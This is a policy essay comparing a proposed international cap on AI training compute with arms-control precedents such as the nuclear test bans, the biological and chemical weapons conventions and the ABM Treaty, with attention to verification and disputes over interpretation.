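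The greater difference is in the evidence. Governments know what nuclear weapons do to cities, and by 1972 Washington and Moscow both knew that they could not stop each other's missiles. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, and AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave estimates both above and below the game's 9% threshold. Two sensible governments could therefore disagree about which game they are playing, even with the same evidence.

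Rival powers have often kept racing despite the danger to themselves. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes how pathogens escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories, and how American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks. Criminals also stole cyberweapons from the US government and used them. These dangers crossed borders, as an AI accident would, yet the programs continued. Leaders may have thought the risks were small or manageable, as many officials now seem to think about AI.

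If governments became convinced of the danger, the case for restraint could be stronger than the basic game implies. In that game, two racers are no more dangerous than one, but a second project could cause a catastrophe even if the first didn't. Suppose each racer brought an independent 15% risk. If both raced, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 28%, and each would get −277.5. A state that held back while its rival raced would get −235, so it should stop even if its rival did not. This assumes that the leader's AI could not prevent an accident in the other country, which an extremely powerful system might be able to do.

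Vulnerability to an AI accident may also be easier to escape than vulnerability to nuclear missiles. Better safety methods would lower *p*, and a state that privately believed it had cut its own risk from 15% to 5% would want to race again. Sharing the methods would remove that advantage, but if it cut the risk to 5% for both states, they would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty that had relied only on fear of an accident would then need inspections that could catch cheating early.

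## Have states accepted limits on developing or testing weapons before?

States have occasionally accepted limits on developing or testing weapons. Most arms control treaties restrict how many weapons a country may deploy or how it may use them, but not its weapons research. The main exceptions are the limits on nuclear tests and the bans on biological and chemical weapons. These agreements bind armed forces, so they are precedents for an AI training cap that covers defense programs. But the test limits let the major powers keep nuclear weapons that already worked, and the bans covered weapons those powers did not much need.

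### Which stage do treaties restrict?

A weapon passes through roughly six stages: research, development, testing, production, deployment and use. The table sorts some well-known agreements by the earliest stage they restrict.

| Earliest stage restricted | Agreement | Which of the United States, Russia (or the Soviet Union) and China accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Research | No agreement between rival powers | None |
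| Development | Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | All three |
| Development | Bans on anti-personnel mines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017) | None |
| Testing | Limited Test Ban (1963), Threshold Test Ban (1974) | United States and Soviet Union |
| Testing | Comprehensive Test Ban (1996) | All three signed, but it is not in force |
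| Production | Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | United States |
| Deployment | SALT I (1972), New START (2010) | United States and Soviet Union or Russia |
| Use | Geneva Protocol on poison gas (1925), ban on blinding lasers (1995) | All three |

Governments have practical reasons to limit weapons late in development rather than at the research stage. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but not a team of designers, and the same research often serves both civilian and military purposes. Between 1868 and 1936, European powers signed treaties on gas, submarines, aircraft and warships. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that none of these treaties tried to restrict chemistry or the internal combustion engine.

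Most limits on weapons research have been terms that victors imposed on defeated states. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its facilities for researching them. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a ban on research into more efficient AI training, which would therefore be new among states of equal standing.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also applies before a weapon exists, because it bars most of its members from making nuclear weapons. But it allows nuclear weapons for the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, which have the kind of militaries that a universal training cap would most need to bind.

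### What did the nuclear test limits leave to the laboratories?

Limits on nuclear tests are the closest parallel to a cap on AI training. Both restrict a particular step in development that comes before anything enters service and that a rival has some chance of measuring.

**The Limited Test Ban of 1963** grew out of public fear of radioactive fallout, according to the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could still test underground if no radioactive debris crossed their borders. Earlier talks on a complete ban had failed because the Soviet Union rejected the inspections that the United States and Britain wanted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' short history, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*.

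The treaty removed most of the fallout but left the weapons programs largely intact. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who took part in later talks, recalls that both superpowers kept testing intensively underground (Timerbaev (2007), *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*). They could do this because fallout was a side effect that underground testing could contain. Loss of control over an AI model is harder to separate from the abilities a military wants, so an AI agreement that restricted military programs as little as the treaty did would need a safe way to train very capable models, which nobody yet has.

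**The Threshold Test Ban of 1974** is closer to a training cap because it set a numerical limit. It banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Timerbaev writes that by the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads and had much less need for very large tests. Between 1969 and 1973, the United States detonated seven devices above the future limit and the Soviet Union detonated 18.

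Neither military chose the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet weapons and defense ministries wanted a quota for each size of test, with roughly one or two above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on for smaller yields. Soviet diplomats thought this scheme was so complicated that it would need stricter monitoring than Moscow would allow. A former American official told Timerbaev that the US military had wanted a limit of 600 kilotons. Henry Kissinger considered this too high and agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. He then had President Nixon propose 150 at the Moscow summit. Leonid Brezhnev accepted, and Premier Alexei Kosygin rebuked Gromyko for holding out for 200.

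Timerbaev tells this part secondhand, though he thinks it fairly reliable. If it is right, leaders who wanted better relations overruled armed forces that wanted a looser limit, but the tests in question mattered less than they had before. By contrast, Scher and colleagues propose an AI training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well below what the strongest models already use, and defense ministries expect to need models above it.

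Designers could also get around the 150-kiloton limit by testing a large warhead at reduced power and calculating how it would perform at full power. FAS says the limit reduced the explosive force of new warheads, but in the late 1980s the United States still produced one for its submarines, the W88, with an estimated yield of about 475 kilotons. A training cap would be stricter because a laboratory cannot obtain a large model without carrying out the training run.

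Verification took 16 years to settle. At first each side relied on its own seismic instruments and exchanged data about the rock at the test sites. Neither country ratified the treaty for years, though both announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the treaty stalled in the Senate during the Reagan administration amid arguments over Soviet cheating. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these joint experiments with leading to ratification in 1990. The final rules allowed on-site inspection of any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons.

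**The Comprehensive Test Ban of 1996** prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion," however small. It does not stop laboratories from designing warheads, simulating them on supercomputers or running experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Lewis and Stein (2025) note in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the US Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons all the time through such simulations and experiments. States may also keep building and deploying warheads.

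The nuclear test ban costs least to countries that have already tested the most. The world's nuclear powers have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Experts warned in 2025 that new American tests would prompt other countries to test too and give them a chance to catch up (Losey (2025), *Experts*). China had carried out 45 tests when it signed, so it accepted a freeze that preserved an American lead in knowledge. This is a little encouraging for a cap on AI training. But China already had an arsenal that could deter an attack, and it was free to build more warheads of the designs it had tested.

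### Why is the Comprehensive Test Ban still not in force?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have all ratified it, and 35 have, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when opponents doubted that anyone could detect small tests and that the American arsenal would stay reliable without testing. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the speaker of its parliament complained that the United States had failed to ratify for 23 years.

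Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a nuclear explosion this century. Lamberth and Scharre argue that the legal status of an agreement matters little, and that states mostly comply because they fear their rivals will answer a violation in kind. The unratified test ban fits that view. If they are right, one government's decision to resume testing could quickly end the restraint.

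Nuclear testing nearly resumed in late 2025. On October 30, President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein note that the department doesn't test nuclear weapons, and that some people thought he meant explosions while others thought he meant missiles. Russia also threatened to resume testing (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). The Russian government blames the United States for the test ban treaty's failure to take effect (Kommersant, *Договор, не испытанный временем*, 2026). As of October 2026, Trump's announcement was still a threat, according to the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty.

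In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. China called the charge groundless. The treaty organization's sensors recorded two tiny seismic events that day, but the network can reliably identify a nuclear explosion only at about 500 tons of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, estimated that an ordinary underground explosion with that signal would have yielded 3 to 15 tons. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American charge, and it did not rule out a small earthquake.

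A state secretly testing a nuclear weapon can muffle the explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) explains that in rock like that at China's test site, muffling can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. If China did carry out a muffled test, the true yield could have been anywhere from about 60 to 600 tons. According to a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences study that Liang cites, such tests would help with safety and simple low-yield weapons if they were below 100 tons, and with improving the design of implosion weapons if they were between 100 tons and a kiloton.

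Like limits on nuclear testing, a cap on AI training would raise the question of whether violations too small to detect could still matter. Nuclear weapons designers can answer it fairly precisely from decades of tests, but AI developers could not, because a better algorithm might make a small training run next year as useful as a large one this year.

The treaty's short-notice inspections might settle a dispute like the one over 2020, but they cannot begin until the treaty is in force. Giving 44 countries a veto over entry into force was a serious mistake, and Scher and colleagues avoid it by letting the United States and China start alone. Meanwhile, governments are looking for other ways to check on testing. In September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which runs the American weapons laboratories, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to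 improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. China also raised the idea of reciprocal visits to nuclear laboratories, according to a single unnamed source in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026).

### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defense, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His decision was unusual. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 that found unilateral restraint to be rare, although Nixon acted in peacetime. The American military gave up little, because biological weapons act slowly and unpredictably on a battlefield and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack.

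The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It applies at an earlier stage than the test bans, since members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. But it has no inspectors, and a member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

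The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its weapons program. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how big the program was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

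This is the worst precedent for a training cap, because a major military power signed a ban on development, broke it on a huge scale and kept the extent secret for well over a decade. Nixon's renunciation did not reassure Soviet officials, because they had no way to check it. In 2001, the United States rejected a nearly finished set of inspection rules, partly to protect secrets in its biodefense program and drug industry.

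A cap on training compute would in one respect be easier to check than a ban on biological weapons, because inspectors would only have to establish how much computation a training run had used. Inspectors of a biological laboratory have to judge why scientists are doing the work, since they may grow anthrax to make a weapon or to test a vaccine. A large training run is also harder to hide than a weapons laboratory, which can look like any other laboratory.

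### A chemical weapons ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also bans development, and it created a permanent inspectorate in The Hague. Members declare their stocks and factories, and inspectors visit civilian chemical plants and watch members destroy their weapons. By July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, members had eliminated all of the roughly 72,000 metric tons they had declared. No other treaty has led major powers to destroy an entire class of weapons under international inspection.

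Inspectors have had less success with undeclared weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet scientists developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denies involvement and had announced a year earlier that it had destroyed its stockpile. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at military sites, but no member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years.

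The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that militaries will admit foreign inspectors when they no longer need the weapons being inspected. It is weaker evidence of what they would accept for a program they still value. Like the convention, a training cap would probably work well at declared sites and badly at hidden ones, though a data center large enough to train a frontier model would be much harder to hide than a few liters of nerve agent.

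### Did any of these treaties exempt armed forces?

None of the test bans or weapons conventions exempts the military. Negotiators worried instead about an exemption for civilian uses. In the 1960s and 1970s, both superpowers used nuclear explosions for engineering, such as digging canals or increasing the flow of gas. The Threshold Test Ban did not cover these explosions, and the Soviet Union, which eventually carried out 124, wanted to continue them.

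The U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty* says there is no essential difference in technology between a nuclear device for peaceful use and a weapon. Either side could therefore have passed off a weapon test as an engineering project. The Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* says the Ford administration considered the 1974 treaty incomplete without a second one covering peaceful explosions. In 1976 the two countries capped individual peaceful explosions at the same 150 kilotons. The 1976 treaty also let each side send observers to the other's largest group explosions, but did not let them see how the devices worked.

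Safety advocates make the same argument in reverse when they oppose a defense exemption for AI. The 1976 treaty shows that rivals can accept this reasoning, though they gave up little by doing so. The largest Soviet peaceful explosions reached about 140 kilotons, and the United States had not carried out one since 1973.

The conventions on biological and chemical weapons allow defensive work. Under the chemical convention, a member may keep up to one metric ton of the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks, if it declares them and admits inspectors. A small declared allowance for AI might appeal to a defense ministry that wanted a strong model for cyber defense. It would be harder to contain than the chemical allowance, however, because a military could copy one permitted model onto as many computers as it had.

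The precedents don't show that a military will give up a general-purpose tool. Armies that renounced biological and chemical weapons kept vaccines, fuels and explosives, and the nuclear powers kept their warheads. A cap on AI training, by contrast, would hold back improvements in logistics planning as well as in cyberweapons.

### Would a training cap meet the conditions for success?

Lamberth and Scharre explain the record by desirability and feasibility. Desirability is the balance, from their earlier work, between a weapon's military value and its horror. Feasibility depends on whether a rule is clear, whether states can comply with it, whether they can check on each other, and how many must take part.

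AI's **military value** counts heavily against a training cap. Lamberth and Scharre expect that militaries will hesitate to limit AI because they see it as "game-changing," even if their spending doesn't match their rhetoric. A cap would also affect every military use of a general-purpose model. Lamberth and Scharre think a total ban on military AI is unworkable and prefer limits on particular uses. A cap is less drastic than a total ban, since armed forces could keep their existing models, but it is much broader than a rule about one kind of weapon.

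It is uncertain whether AI inspires enough **horror** for states to accept limits. AI has no equivalent of the gas victims of the First World War, but Lamberth and Scharre also count weapons that destabilize relations between states by provoking a costly arms race or giving one side a reason to strike first. Fears of such instability helped produce the ban on nuclear weapons in space and the limits on missile defense. These fears are probably the most promising basis for a training cap, because military leaders can take them seriously without believing that AI will escape control.

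**Clarity** is one advantage of a cap. States at war have generally kept to complete bans better than to rules with exceptions, and vague or narrow rules are easier to evade. The 1899 ban on poison gas covered only gas released from projectiles, so at Ypres in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters. "No training above 10²⁴ FLOP" is a much clearer rule than "no dangerous AI." A state might still split one large run into several smaller ones, so the agreement would need a rule for adding them up.

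**Ability to comply** also favors training limits. In August 1940, German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and mutual restraint in bombing cities collapsed. Nobody could predict a nuclear bomb's yield exactly, so the two sides in the Threshold Test Ban agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would lead to consultations and would not count as violations. A developer can calculate a training run's compute in advance and stop it at the limit, so accidental breaches should be rarer. A government would still need firm control over its own agencies and contractors.

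**Verification** is the hardest feasibility condition to meet, because a weapon's owner can replace its software within hours of an inspection. Restricting large-scale computing avoids this problem. Lamberth and Scharre consider training the best stage to restrict, since a finished model is easy to copy and takes far less computing power to run. They add that the restriction can work despite some evasion, because a cheater needs a great many chips. But their example is the American export controls of 2022, which can tolerate more evasion than a treaty between rivals could.

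**The number of countries** that would need to agree is small for now. Cold War arms control was easier because two superpowers could settle most of it between them, and the United States and China hold a similar position in frontier AI. More countries would gradually join them if training became cheaper. The political climate, however, is worse than it was for much of the Cold War. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the old model of superpower arms control can work for three nuclear rivals.

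The speed of AI development is a further difficulty. Perry World House thinks people often overstate this problem, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology and an agreement made now would have time to work. That argument is good for rules on how militaries use AI, such as in nuclear command, but weaker for a training cap, which has to keep up with the laboratories. Slow adoption also helps a cap by giving states time to agree on one before their armed forces depend on the models. Lamberth and Scharre note that states have banned some weapons before any army relied on them, including blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed. But each new generation of models that armed forces put into service will make the next one harder to give up.

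## How did the ABM Treaty restrict development and testing, and why did it end?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from field-testing many kinds of missile defense. It did not restrict laboratory research, because neither side could monitor it. The treaty lasted almost 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build defenses against countries that had never joined it, such as North Korea. The treaty is a useful precedent for a cap on AI training because two rival militaries accepted limits on a technology that both were still developing.

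### Why did both sides fear missile defenses?

An anti-ballistic missile system is designed to destroy long-range missiles or their warheads in flight. In 1972 these systems used large radars to track incoming warheads and nuclear-armed interceptor missiles to destroy them. The Soviet Union had built one around Moscow, and the United States was building one in North Dakota to protect missile silos.

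Missile defenses could weaken the threat of retaliation that deterred each superpower from attacking. A country with a partial defense might strike first, destroy most of its rival's missiles on the ground and hope to intercept the rest. Its rival would therefore build more missiles to overcome the defense. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told members of Congress in June 1972 that limiting defenses would reduce the incentive to build more missiles, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*.

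The race had already started. Early Soviet work on defenses helped persuade the United States to put several warheads on each missile. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, later said that Washington had considered expanding its forces to as many as 50,000 warheads to overcome the defenses it expected.

Soviet leaders were slow to accept this reasoning. In 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin resisted President Johnson's arguments for strict limits on missile defenses. The Soviets changed their minds over the next few years, probably in part because American defensive technology was clearly better than theirs.

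### What did the treaty allow?

The State Department (1972) explained in a letter to Nixon that the treaty barred each country from defending its whole territory against ballistic missiles. Each could have two defense sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each site. In 1974 the two countries reduced this to one site each.

In Article V, each side promised "not to develop, test, or deploy" missile defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Such systems could spread quickly beyond a permitted site, and one in orbit would inherently cover the whole country. An attached text, Agreed Statement D, required the two sides to discuss fixed systems that used "other physical principles," such as lasers, and to amend the treaty before either could deploy one.

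The table shows how most officials in both countries understood these rules until 1985.

| Type of defense | Laboratory research | Field testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed on land, 1972 technology | Allowed | Allowed at agreed ranges | Two sites, later one |
| Fixed on land, new technology | Allowed | Allowed at agreed ranges | Banned without an amendment |
| At sea, in the air, in space or mobile on land | Allowed | Banned | Banned |

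The treaty also had a numerical threshold that resembles a limit on training compute. A large radar with an electronically steered beam can guide interceptors even if its owner built it to direct air traffic. The negotiators therefore capped the product of such a radar's average power in watts and its antenna area in square meters at three million for most purposes. Early-warning radars could exceed the cap, but new ones had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, which made them of little use for defending the interior. Radars for tracking objects in space or verifying treaty compliance were also exempt.

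Each side checked on the other with national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other intelligence equipment. The treaty forbade interfering with this equipment or deliberately hiding anything from it, but did not provide for on-site inspections. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, met to discuss suspected violations.

### Where did "development" begin?

The treaty banned the development of mobile defenses without defining "development." Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that development began when a prototype or a rough working model left the laboratory for field testing. The limits began at that point because satellites could observe a test range but not the inside of a laboratory. Soviet negotiators implicitly accepted this definition, though the two sides never wrote it into an agreed text.

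The line also suited the Pentagon. The United States was secretly developing fixed, land-based lasers, and in 1971 Nixon instructed his negotiators to protect tests of these lasers while seeking a ban on mobile ones. Lasers strong enough to destroy a missile were then so large that few people expected one in orbit soon. General Bruce Palmer, the acting Army chief of staff, told senators that the service chiefs had agreed to the limits on futuristic systems. The chiefs had accepted a real restriction on development, but it mostly affected weapons that seemed a long way off.

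The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* cited testimony supporting a looser view of how far permitted work could go. According to the CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, the Soviet Union wanted a stricter limit for weapons in space in the 1980s, with research stopping once someone had built a mockup or model. A ban that began so early would have been much harder to check by satellite.

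### A radar in the wrong place

In the summer of 1983 the United States announced it had detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The radar was far from the border and faced across Soviet territory, which broke the treaty's rule for early-warning radars. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty exempted. Paul Nitze had helped negotiate the treaty and by 1985 was advising President Reagan on arms control. In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a memorandum from that October, he acknowledged that the exemption had no conditions. He thought the American charge depended on reading the exemption in light of the treaty's overall purpose.

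The Soviet Union did not offer to dismantle the radar unconditionally until September 1989, after its relations with the United States had improved. Satellites had detected the violation without needing Soviet permission, but detection alone did not make the Soviet Union dismantle the radar. The military danger was fairly small, because the radar was easy to destroy and badly designed for guiding interceptors. In 1988 the Pentagon said it had no evidence that the Soviet Union was mass-producing radars or interceptors beyond what the permitted site at Moscow required.

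American compliance was also questionable. The United States built new early-warning radars in Greenland and England, although the treaty said such radars should be on the edge of a country's own territory.

The Krasnoyarsk radar shows the risk of basing exemptions on purpose. The Soviet Union could defend the radar by claiming a permitted use, and nobody could settle the matter from its size. An AI treaty that allowed larger training runs for cyber defense would invite the same dispute.

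### Did the treaty ban tests of lasers in space?

In March 1983 Reagan called for a defense that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) studied lasers and other weapons that might destroy missiles from orbit. The ABM Treaty allowed laboratory work on them, but the program would eventually have to test them in space.

On October 6, 1985, Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of systems that used new physical concepts and banned only their deployment. This became known as the broad interpretation. Its defenders argued that the treaty defined a missile defense as the interceptors, launchers and radars of 1972. Under that definition, the ban in Article V would not apply to a laser. Only Agreed Statement D would apply, and it restricted only deployment.

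The best textual evidence for the broad interpretation is Statement D's reference to systems "created in the future," which suggests that somebody might be free to create them. Senator Mitch McConnell (1987), in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, submitted findings by Republican committee staff, who also argued that Statement D would be superfluous if the rest of the treaty already covered future technology. They considered the broad interpretation vital to national survival because they believed the Soviet Union was ahead in defenses of this kind.

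Harbour (1989) gives a more convincing reading in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*. The treaty defines a missile defense by its function, as a system "to counter strategic ballistic missiles." It then describes such systems as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, and the word "currently" would be pointless if the list were complete. Statement D also calls the future devices "ABM systems," and Article V bans ABM systems in space. The history supports Harbour too, since Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told senators in writing in 1972 that the ban on developing space-based defenses applied to lasers.

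Nitze considered the legal question ambiguous, because the negotiating record showed Soviet reluctance to limit futuristic systems. But he advised McFarlane against provoking a fight over it. The traditional reading left enough room for SDI's planned five-year, $26 billion program. Nitze also warned that reading sentences in isolation might undermine Washington's own case against the Krasnoyarsk radar.

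Congress and American allies objected so strongly that within days Secretary of State George Shultz said the program would keep to the restrictive interpretation, though he called the new one "fully justified". In 1987 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said the administration could not reinterpret the treaty on its own, according to the Associated Press' *Report opposes treaty reinterpretation to allow for expanded ‘Star Wars’ testing*. Later that year Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the restrictive interpretation. When the Senate approved a treaty on medium-range missiles in 1988, it added a condition that no president could reinterpret that treaty in a way that contradicted what officials had told senators.

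A dispute over testing outside the laboratory had by then helped prevent an agreement at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed eliminating all offensive ballistic missiles, but Gorbachev wanted SDI confined to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Nazarkin (2024), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, blames missile defense for the failure both there and at Geneva the year before. He notes that the two countries had switched positions since the 1960s, when Moscow had resisted limits on defenses.

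Even people who agreed on the traditional reading could disagree about whether it allowed a particular experiment. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, John Rhinelander, a lawyer who had worked on the treaty, told Nitze that the real issue was what counted as a component. In a 1988 memorandum, the Pentagon stretched the answer to defend a plan to fire a laser from orbit at rockets, arguing partly that the rockets would be accelerating downward, whereas real missiles accelerate upward.

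Nitze had discussed a remedy with the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov. It would set a capability threshold for each technology, such as lasers, and restrict only devices above it, much as the treaty already did for radars. The two sides would no longer have had to argue about a device's purpose, but someone would still have had to measure its capability.

### How did the treaty end?

The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional interpretation in 1993. By then the United States was more worried about shorter-range missiles, like those Iraq had fired in the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty did not restrict defenses against them, but a good enough defense against a medium-range missile might also stop a long-range one.

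In September 1997 the United States and Russia signed agreements on which missile defenses the treaty covered. The agreements relied mainly on the targets used in tests. A defense against shorter-range missiles could not be tested against a target that flew faster than 5 kilometers per second or farther than 3,500 kilometers. A rival could observe both the target's speed and its range. The administration said the agreements would not hold back any American system. Some members of Congress feared that the Pentagon would restrain itself anyway to avoid long arguments with the Russians, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000). The agreements never took effect.

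The George W. Bush administration wanted to end the treaty altogether. Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz (2001), in *Wolfowitz Says U.S. Will Move Beyond ABM Treaty*, asked senators to imagine a small, hostile state that attacked a neighbor and used its missiles to keep American forces away. According to Dawn's *The ABM Treaty*, the administration saw Article V's ban on mobile and space-based systems as the obstacle. In October 2001 the Pentagon postponed tests in which a ship's radar would have tracked a long-range missile, because the tests might have violated the treaty.

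Bush gave notice on December 13, 2001, and the United States left the treaty on June 13, 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Either side could leave on six months' notice if it judged that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, so the United States could withdraw without violating the treaty or accusing Russia of violating it. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia still had far more warheads than the planned defenses could stop.

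The American program has since grown well beyond Wolfowitz's scenario. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a missile shield for the whole country, now called Golden Dome, and in May he put its cost at $175 billion. The plan includes interceptors in orbit, which the treaty would have barred the United States from even testing. Russia and China have called the plan destabilizing.

### Why had both militaries accepted it?

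One explanation is that defense was futile. An attacker could add warheads and decoys more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors, and even one warhead that got through could destroy a city. Consistent with this, the United States completed its permitted site in 1975 and soon shut it down because the protection was not worth the running costs.

Soviet behavior fits less well. Moscow kept and modernized its missile defense site, and it paid for more than 9,000 anti-aircraft missile launchers, although the US Air Force was confident its bombers could get past them. Soviet generals were evidently willing to spend a lot on defenses of doubtful value. They probably accepted the treaty less because they thought defense was useless than because they feared an American system would be better than theirs.

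Cost mattered to both sides, especially the United States. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that building four sites instead of one would have cost over $15 billion more in 1989 prices. American commanders were also giving up a program that Congress might have cut anyway. In 1969 the Senate had approved its first phase by a single vote, after protests against putting nuclear-armed interceptors near cities.

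The treaty was also part of a trade, in which the Soviet Union wanted to stop American defenses and the United States wanted to stop the growth of the Soviet missile force. They signed a five-year freeze on missile launchers on the same day as the treaty, and the freeze could take effect only if the treaty did, according to the State Department's letter. The trade still mattered to American officers in 1996. According to the Congressional Record, General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that changing or leaving the treaty might endanger Russian approval of START II, an agreement to cut nuclear forces.

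The trade seems to best explain the agreement as a whole, though it worked only because neither military expected much from the defenses it gave up. By 2001 all these reasons had weakened. Stopping a few North Korean missiles looked possible even if stopping a thousand Soviet ones did not, the United States could afford to try, and it needed less from a much weaker Russia. Russia retaliated the day after the American withdrawal by declaring that START II no longer bound it, but Washington considered the withdrawal worth that loss.

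### Would the same rule work for AI?

Unlike a missile test, a training run takes place indoors, and satellite images cannshow whether a data center is training a model, running one or forecasting the weather. If a treaty can limit only what rivals can observe, an AI treaty would have to start with, for example, the construction of large data centers and their electricity use.

How low such a limit could go depends on the size of the hardware. An H100 chip and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts. The 16,000 chips that could match the largest current training runs in ten weeks would need about 20 megawatts, plus cooling, which would be hard to conceal completely. But in about a year, 32 chips could reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues, using about as much power as 30 American homes, which is too little for satellites to detect. A treaty that relied on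 satellites alone, as the ABM Treaty mostly did, could perhaps support a cap near today's frontier, but not one as low as 10²⁴. This is why the draft by Scher and colleagues needs inspectors inside military sites, which neither superpower had to accept in 1972.

The ABM Treaty also gave each side plenty of time to respond to a violation. In 1988 the Pentagon's SDI office estimated that the Soviet Union would need until after 2000 to build a nationwide defense, even if it abandoned the treaty at once. Under an AI treaty, a state that already had enough chips could train a forbidden model in weeks and copy it the same day. Other countries would need warning earlier, while the state was collecting chips or building data centers. The ABM Treaty's rules on radars provided this kind of early warning, because large radars took years to build and a nationwide defense required them. But neither country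 had a national network of such radars in 1972, whereas the United States and China already have many large data centers, so an AI treaty would have to monitor existing data centers as well as new ones.

The ABM Treaty did not restrict research. An AI treaty that followed it would have to drop the draft's ban on research into more efficient training, so its cap would become less effective sooner. Research also created pressure to loosen the ABM Treaty, because SDI's scientists needed tests in space, which the treaty restricted, to find out whether their ideas worked. That pressure could build faster with AI, because researchers can try many new training methods in small runs that stay below the cap.

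A clear number would not prevent disputes about interpretation either. Developers might improve a model's abilities by a method the treaty did not count as training, and a government that wanted the result could argue that the method was legal, much as the Reagan administration did with lasers. A functional definition, covering anything that makes a model more capable, would cover such methods but would be much harder to measure than FLOP. The 1972 negotiators used a functional definition for missile defenses and a number for radars, and an AI treaty would probably need both too.

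Congress kept the United States to the traditional reading in the 1980s because senators had a public record of what officials had told them in 1972, and because Congress controlled the money for tests. China has no legislature that could overrule its leaders in this way. This difference gives some support to Dodge and Hochberg's worry that the rule of law would bind only the American side, although the American government was the one that tried to loosen the ABM Treaty's wording.

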